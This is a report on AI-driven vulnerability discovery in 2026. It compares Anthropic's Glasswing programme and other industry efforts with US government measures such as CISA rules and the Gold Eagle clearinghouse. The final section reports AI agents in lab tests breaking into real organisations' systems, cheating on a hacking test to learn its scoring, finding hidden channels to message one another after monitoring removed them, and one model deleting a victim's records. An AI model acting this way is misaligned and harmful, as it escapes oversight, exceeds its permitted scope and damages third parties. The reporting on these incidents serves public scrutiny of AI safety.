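Anthropic chose partners whose software many other organisations depend on. The launch group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

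This was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, because a repair to Apple's or Microsoft's code protects customers who have never heard of Glasswing. But Anthropic chose the first group, and hospitals, utilities and port authorities had no say in it. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who study AI and cybersecurity, wrote in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that the group leaned heavily towards large American firms, and warned that managed access separates AI "haves and have-nots".

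Some partners also gained an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could learn to use Mythos while smaller security firms could not buy it. JPMorganChase could search its systems with a model that most other banks did not have. Tews's proposal that government should protect competition would address this, but officials would have to examine how a company picks its partners, and government would then be doing more than following industry's lead.

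Another objection is that Anthropic created much of the urgency itself. Tews acknowledges that Anthropic's own technology helped create the problem, but credits the company for responding to it. Anthropic argues that other companies would soon have built similar models anyway. In July, UK AISI measured a short lag between closed and open-weight models, which supports this argument.

Still, Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before anyone else and chose when to announce it, so it had more time to prepare than a government agency that learned of the model in April. A fair comparison of their speed would account for that head start.

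### Finding flaws

The programme was clearly faster at this stage. After one month, Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

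The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners who found the most vulnerabilities were also the most willing to reply.

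Outsiders can still verify only a small part of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect told the public to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributed 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. That was about 0.5% of the entries published that year.

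Garrity's count is useful for checking Anthropic's publicity, but it doesn't measure the partners' work well. It covers flaws attributable to Anthropic, and a partner would normally take the credit for a flaw it finds in its own product. Companies also don't usually publish a CVE entry for a flaw in software that only they run.

The evidence on accuracy is better for open-source software, because Anthropic paid outside security firms to check the findings. By May, the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

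None of this shows that a company has to run such a programme, because most of the speed came from the model, and a government agency with access can use it too. The Pentagon was already using Mythos in May to find and patch flaws across the US government, according to a Reuters report by Babu (2026), *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*.

### Telling the people who can act

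Glasswing began with restrictions on what partners could say. Anthropic told Reuters that it had never used a special non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing, but that partners had asked for confidentiality, which their contracts included. The partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them if their participation became known.

In the week before May 18, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their involvement and share findings, tools, code and advice. They could share these with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, as long as they followed the norms of responsible disclosure.

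Tews treats this change as the best evidence for industry leadership because Anthropic saw that secrecy had become more dangerous than sharing and changed its rules without waiting for an agency. The change came about five weeks after launch, and a federal agency would probably have taken longer to change a regulation. But five weeks is a long time if threats change within hours. During that period, the contracts limited what a partner could tell another company that might have the same flaw. Anthropic and its partners had written those limits, so the change removed an obstacle that industry had created.

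The new rule also makes sharing voluntary. A partner that finds a dangerous flaw in software its competitors use may warn them but does not have to. A duty to warn would be one example of the minimum standards Tews wants government to set. A company cannot easily impose such a duty on customers who could take their business elsewhere.

Anthropic's own reports to open-source maintainers go through a slower process:

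1. A Claude model searches a project's code and records a candidate, a possible vulnerability.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report.
3. Anthropic or the firm sends the report to the project's maintainers, with a suggested patch where possible.
4. The maintainers decide whether to fix the flaw and whether to publish a security advisory.

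As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) had recorded 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%. The firms confirmed 6,009, and only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Some of the others were duplicates of earlier reports, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

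Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings, 63% of all its reports, directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. In October it expanded this faster route with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. Anthropic explained in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did not have enough people to validate what its models found.

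When reports skip the outside check, the maintainers have to do that work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. That confirmation rate is far below the 94% that outside firms confirmed, although one project is a small sample. The firms also use a different test, counting a bug as valid if it is real, even when the maintainers later decide that their program does not need to defend against it.

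Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle. It recommends the service to projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects with the fewest volunteers therefore benefit least from the faster route.

### Fixing the code

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November 2, or 12.4%. The share had doubled since May, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled:

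| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported an average of about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three a day. Many of the reports were recent, so the share of flaws patched may rise. Anthropic also thinks it misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

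Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which would be 4.3% of those reported, and only 15 of these were new since early September. The ledger withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain much of the difference from 629, but maintainers are falling further behind by either count.

Much of this work depends on volunteers. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. They had also been receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. A serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and a volunteer who receives ten such reports cannot spend two weeks on each.

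Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have patched theirs. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 was generally available and less capable than Mythos at this work, but its users still patched over three times as many flaws as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code. A company can assign paid staff to fix its own product, while Anthropic can only report open-source flaws to volunteers.

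The Internet Governance Project's argument about incentives therefore applies well to Mozilla or Cloudflare, but less well to a shared library that thousands of companies use and nobody pays for. Each of those companies would benefit from a repair but can wait for someone else to do it.

On November 16, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will wait 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90 days for both. If a maintainer does not reply, it will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The wait will still be seven days if attackers are using the flaw.

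According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the reason is that a flaw no longer stays private for months, because if one model can find it, another probably can too. Garrity's figures support this. Entries marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. He had warned that other people would find the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

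The new deadline shows both the strength and the weakness of letting industry lead. Anthropic noticed a change in the threat and rewrote its policy within months, with no public consultation. But most of the people who must meet the deadline do not work for Anthropic, and publishing an unfixed flaw puts their users at risk. Anthropic had also not kept to its old 90-day deadline for some serious flaws, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

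Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and by allowing more time for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. It has also given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can help a maintainer draft a patch, but someone still has to check it. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

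### Installing the fix

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a repair, regardless of how many machines have received it. The 12.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of reported flaws that known patches have removed from every computer in use, and the true share is probably far lower.

Finding vulnerabilities faster can make it harder for customers to keep up with patches. One release from Palo Alto Networks in May contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. Each customer has to install these updates without interrupting its work. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that administrators test patches first to avoid failures like the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports around the world. A bank may have a team to do this, but a small water company may have only one person,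 who also handles other IT work.

Anthropic's November policy also leaves those administrators less time. The company will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, down from 45. This makes sense if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch anyway, but it will hurt organisations that need six weeks to install an update.

Garrity found known attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in the file-sharing program Rejetto HTTP File Server. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which is what Glasswing was supposed to achieve. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out undetected attacks.

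The case for industry leadership is weakest at this stage, because AI companies do not control the machines that need the fix. A government can at least pay for security staff and require the organisations it regulates to install the fix by a deadline.

### OpenAI's programme and wider access

Anthropic had started by giving access to a small group of important organisations, while OpenAI argued for broader access with safeguards that varied by user. By June 2026 OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offered qualifying defenders several levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration" and proposed extending the programme to allied democracies over time.

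OpenAI's approach could reach more small defenders, but each additional account is one more that an attacker could steal or obtain by lying. Anthropic's smaller group was easier to supervise but left more people out. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the designs but don't say how many flaws OpenAI's users had found or fixed, so the results are harder to compare.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's model. In October it merged Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a few organisations permitted to test safety systems.

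The access tier Anthropic assigns a customer largely determines whether its model will help with an attack. The Hacker News reports results for Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

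*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic also recruited 11 firms for a programme to help defend industrial systems. The programme begins to reach organisations that Glasswing first left out, through companies that may already serve them.

Ee and Kraprayoon think that wider access will not be enough, whichever company provides it. Writing in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, they argued that restricting a model gives defenders extra time but no plan for using it. They proposed a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. It would have three parts:

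- **Triage** means deciding whom to help first. They would give priority to energy, water, transport and communications, and to software that many sectors share. Helping cloud and security companies that already have many customers would also spread the benefits quickly.
- **Translation** means turning a model into a tool that a hospital or utility can safely use. National laboratories could test tools on digital copies of industrial control systems. A US health research agency, ARPA-H, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them.
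- **Distribution** means sending people as well as software. Engineers would work inside organisations that cannot afford to hire them, perhaps through a national service programme like AmeriCorps.

They expect markets to be slow to do this on their own. Small utilities are a fragmented group of customers with little money, so security companies have little reason to design products for them, and AI companies don't know how their systems work. This directly challenges the Internet Governance Project's view that operators' own interests will produce enough security once they have the tools.

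Tews wants government to "fill the gaps industry cannot or will not address on its own", and a small utility's shortage of staff could be one of those gaps. But in Tews's plan, officials wait to learn from industry before they act. The shortage was already well known before Mythos, so waiting for AI companies to go first would not teach the government anything new about it, and hiring and training the people to fix it could take years.

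## How fast have governments acted?

Tews claims that government is too slow for AI threats. That depends partly on when it acted, so the table lists the main steps the US government took in the six months after Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026.

| Action | Date in 2026 | Days after April 7 | Against its own deadline or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI signs testing agreements with three more companies | May 5 | 28 | No deadline |
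| President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | June 2 | 56 | 12 days after the first planned signing |
| Commerce Department sends Anthropic an export-control letter | June 12 | 66 | 3 days after the models' release |
| CISA sets new patching deadlines for federal agencies | June | 84 at most | Before its July 2 deadline |
| White House launches the vulnerability clearinghouse | July 14 | 98 | 12 days late |
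| Testing framework due | August 1 | 116 | On time, according to the White House |
| Trump announces an AI task force | October 4 | 180 | No deadline |
| Agencies publish guidance on secure test environments | Mid-October | About 190 | About three months after the July incidents |

Some of these government actions were quick by industry's standards. CAISI took 28 days to sign up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, about a week less than Anthropic took to loosen the confidentiality terms in its partners' contracts. CAISI's talks with the three companies may have begun before April, though, in which case the agreements took longer than 28 days.

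The executive order could have come sooner. Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other trusted partners, and the signed version allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, otherwise considered the two texts "practically the same document". So at least 12 of the 56 days were spent on a dispute that had little to do with drafting speed.

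The White House says the testing framework met its deadline, but it is the only source for this. Officials did not immediately explain what agencies would measure or how they would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026, Reuters).

OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks. The October federal guidance on preventing such accidents took about twice as long and is not binding. The comparison is a little unfair, because three agencies had to agree on advice for every developer, which is harder than describing one accident.

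State governments have also started to act. Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on August 10, 125 days after the Mythos announcement, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a review by the law firm Wiley Rein. The program is meant to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator has told the firms it supervises to consider whether they need to find and fix flaws faster.

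### Orders to a single company

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was the fastest response to a particular event, sent one day after White House officials heard about the jailbreak. One cabinet secretary could send it without a new law, budget or staff.

Most of what slows government down also gives other people a chance to object. The letter took effect before outsiders could check the evidence and before security teams that relied on Mythos 5 could object. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell what would bring them a similar letter. The government also took 18 days to lift the last of the controls, much longer than it had taken to make the decision.

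The request that OpenAI limit its launch of GPT-5.6 had some of the same drawbacks, because outsiders never learned how officials decided which customers to approve.

CISA issued its patching rules within a month of the executive order and made them public, which shows that a quick order can also be public. But the rules bind only federal civilian agencies, and a flaw in the systems of a private hospital or water company could do as much harm.

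### The clearinghouse

The June order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It launched on July 14, according to Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The Treasury hosts it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, The Record reports in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

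Gold Eagle is built around VINCE, a reporting platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, anyone can use VINCE to report a flaw to the programme. Officials check the reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and pass the findings to the people who can fix them. They also try to spread the search across more software, so that teams with powerful models do not all examine the same program. CISA already used VINCE for ordinary disclosure, which probably helped the agencies launch Gold Eagle six weeks after the order.

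Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at launch, the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. Two weeks later, the law firm K&L Gates (2026) found that officials had still not issued guidance on how companies could take part. CISA had published some guidance by early September, when Wiley Rein reviewed the programme.

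It is hard to tell what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House (2026) said at the launch that it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but didn't say how many reports it had received or patches it had distributed. Wiley Rein's review doesn't give these figures either. Outsiders can use Anthropic's dashboard to work out what share of its reported flaws maintainers have patched, which nobody can do for Gold Eagle. The administration also hasn't named the companies taking part, though Anthropic has said it will take part.

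Industry had already started similar projects. The Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, had created Akrites to help open-source projects find and handle flaws. Chainguard, an open-source security company, had set up Athena with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. This supports the view that companies organise faster than governments. But each new project increases the risk that volunteers will receive several reports of the same flaw, which is a good reason to have a central body.

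Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems fair, since removing duplicates would save maintainers time but would not get patches written or installed.

### The record of federal threat sharing

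The Internet Governance Project opposed the clearinghouse partly because of an older federal programme, Automated Indicator Sharing. CISA set it up so that agencies' and companies' computers could exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. The Internet Governance Project wrote that participation had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak, leaving 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants in 2024.

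Figures from an earlier Homeland Security inspector general report, which The Record covered, support this. The programme had 304 participants in 2020 and 135 in 2022. CyberScoop gives the same 2024 figures as the Internet Governance Project, which total 105. That is 65% fewer than in 2020, with most of the drop occurring by 2022. Both groups of participants grew slightly between 2023 and 2024.

The programme reaches more organisations than it counts as participants, because some participants are industry sharing centres that may each pass information on to hundreds of members. The volume of shared indicators also rose in 2024, but a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection, so the programme would lose most of what it offers the public if that platform left.

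Federal sharing of indicators had already fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important agency stopped contributing over security concerns that the inspector general did not specify. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, even while participation was growing.

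GAO nevertheless reported in 2023 that all seven agencies involved had developed the policies and procedures Congress required, and the inspector general's 2025 review also found that CISA had met the law's requirements, according to HSToday's *OIG*. Congress had required a system for sharing information, but agencies could comply without making it useful enough for companies to stay.

Gold Eagle handles software flaws, not signs of attacks, so the older programme's decline does not prove that Gold Eagle will fail. But it also depends on volunteers, and a few AI companies could easily end up supplying most of its reports. If one of them then left, Gold Eagle would have the same weakness as the older programme.

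### A law that keeps expiring

Both programmes rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It also exempts what they share from public-records requests. Congress has let the law lapse twice:

- It expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, in the bill that reopened the federal government, but only until January 30, 2026, as Inside Privacy reported.
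- It expired again on January 30 and returned four days later, with a new end date of September 30, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.
- A stopgap funding bill then moved the end date to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

The Trump administration has asked for a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law. Banks, utilities and other industries want the same, and in November they urged Congress to include it in the annual defence bill, arguing that AI threats made renewal urgent (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

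The Internet Governance Project thinks the law matters less than its supporters believe. It points out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long held that genuine sharing of security information does not break antitrust law. This is a good answer to worries about antitrust, but a company may also fear that a customer will sue or that the information it gives the government will be published, and antitrust policy does not protect it from either. Wiley Rein suggested that contracts might fill some of the gap if the law expired, but each company's lawyers would have to spend time negotiating or reviewing the terms, and a permanent law would save that time.

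CISA had also not decided whether to continue its sharing programme if the law expired. On September 26, 2025, four days before the law expired, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) was still recommending that the agency make that decision. Officials had said it would depend partly on available resources.

### The rule on reporting cyber incidents

The slowest federal action began well before Mythos. A law signed on March 15, 2022 required CISA to write a rule making operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

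In July 2026, CISA expected to finalize its cyber incident reporting rule in September (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A water company can choose whether to tell the agency about a break-in, even if a warning might protect another company from the same attack.

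A lapse in Homeland Security's funding caused part of the delay. It forced CISA to cancel the public meetings on the rule scheduled from March 9 to April 2, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains. CISA held meetings in June, but it had already missed its deadline by then, so the lapse can account for only a few months of the delay.

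Congress planned for most of the wait. It allowed two years for the proposal and another 18 months for the final rule, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). That schedule, about three and a half years, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the time that had passed by November 2026. Companies had used the consultation to ask for a narrower scope, less paperwork and a closer match with other federal rules. Answering these requests takes time, but they are reasonable, since a hospital under attack should not have to describe the same incident to several agencies in different ways.

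CISA moved faster on its reporting form, which it could redesign by itself. On November 9 it released a more detailed version, with questions based on a standard list of attackers' methods, which should make it easier to connect incidents from the same campaign. However, CISA cannot make private companies fill in the form.

### Staff, money and the AI task force

In September, five months after Mythos, CISA was still short of staff. It was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Nick Andersen was its acting director, and in November Chris Butera was its acting head of cybersecurity. CAISI also had no permanent leader.

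The June order assigns more work without providing more money. It makes every task "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, but the funding for this is also unclear.

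The order directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws. Money for writing and installing patches would probably help more, since those are the stages falling behind.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Butera describes the agency as the "national coordinator for critical infrastructure cybersecurity and resilience", so the White House had assigned some of CISA's job to a new group in which CISA had no visible role. AI companies were already dealing with CAISI on testing, the NSA on covered models and the Treasury on Gold Eagle. The task force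 could coordinate these efforts, but without CISA it would lack the agency that has spent years working with the utilities and hospitals that most need help.

### How much would more money help?

More money would speed up some of this work. With enough staff, CISA could check more reports of flaws and give small utilities more direct help, and CAISI could test more models in the few weeks before a release. Steady funding would also have saved the public meetings in the spring.

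Other delays would have happened even if CISA had been larger. A rule that binds thousands of organisations takes years because Congress wants CISA to consult them. Government could shorten the process, but companies would then lose some of their protection against bad rules, a protection Anthropic lacked in June.

Political choices explain much of the rest. More staff at CISA would not have settled the argument over the executive order, and Congress could have renewed the 2015 law without a bigger budget for ten years instead of a few months. Administration officials ordered the pause in CAISI's public reports; it was not caused by a lack of money.

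The government launched Gold Eagle quickly with the people and systems it already had, but a programme needs money most once it is running. Checking the findings from AI models takes far more labour than announcing a place to send them. Even Anthropic, which pays outside firms to check findings, has a large backlog.

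## How well have AI companies policed themselves?

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' computer systems while the companies or a contractor trained or tested them. Nobody had told the models to attack anyone outside the exercise. The companies were responsible for keeping the models contained, noticing when containment failed, warning the victims and deciding what to tell the public.

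### The incidents

**OpenAI.** Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, publicised it before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face had found an intruder in its systems, worked out what the intruder had done, largely by using its own AI tools, and told the police. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that the intruder was an autonomous AI system but not whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days later.

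OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. A talk OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference, complicated that account. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), agents had been leaving each other messages in one of OpenAI's internal systems since May. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used, but within four days they had found another way to communicate.

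OpenAI began investigating an intrusion into its own infrastructure on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. The isolation of the test environment and OpenAI's monitoring had failed. The outage had been a warning sign about a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

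**Anthropic** started looking for similar cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. By July 24, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In one, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

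The models were told that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. It notified the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

That account was incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, which occurred in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. It regretted relying so heavily on the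 models' stated beliefs. The September summary also reported that one model had deleted a victim's records, which the July account had not mentioned.

Meta and Google had also hired Irregular. The technology site The Information first reported Meta's case in early August, and Meta then confirmed it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). It promised a full account once it had all the facts. The public radio reporter Huo Jingnan described Meta's first statement as "very brief and vague" (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*).

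Google's model Gemini entered three organisations' systems in May. Irregular said all the affected AI companies had been told by late July, and Google made sure the three victims knew. But the public learned of the hacks only on September 18, from the Wall Street Journal, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google thought the hacks did not require public disclosure. Google also said the model had stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

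| Company | When the break-ins happened | How the company learned of them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Its own investigation and a call for help to the victim | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement | July 30 |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | A further search in August | September 9 |
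| Meta | Before August | Notice in late July | Early August, first from the press |
| Google | May | Notice in late July | September 18, first from the press |

Most of these discoveries probably trace back to Hugging Face. Its disclosure helped OpenAI understand what had happened, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. The other companies heard about the problem with Irregular's tests around the time Anthropic reported it to Irregular. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, several of the earlier break-ins might still be unknown. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long the companies took to detect the behaviour, and said they had not been watching their models in real time.

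### Who investigated

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the break-in. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment.

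They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, and their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5%.

OpenAI's terms limited the review to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt's summary (2026) lists what was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI had defined the incident as ending on July 13, but the agents were still breaking into its infrastructure after that date. The review is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about how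 it handled the incident.

Greenblatt nevertheless thought that OpenAI had set an "excellent precedent" by supplying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR has since asked for much deeper access in future cases. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

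Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both reviews required the company's consent, so a company with more to hide could offer narrower terms or none.

### Why a company might take too many risks

The economic argument against self-regulation is that a company gets most of the benefit of moving fast but bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an externality.

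Suppose an extra month of security work would cost a company $20 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a $1 billion breach by five percentage points. The work would prevent an expected $50 million of damage (0.05 × $1 billion), so it is worth doing for society as a whole. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, the work would save it an expected $10 million, so it does better by skipping the work. It has a financial reason to do the work only if it expects to bear more than 40% of the damage.

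Companies that wait may lose customers to competitors. The same reasoning applies long before a product goes on sale. After the July attack, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", a slowdown it had avoided until then. Hugging Face had to find the intruder, contain it and check whether customers' data was affected. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

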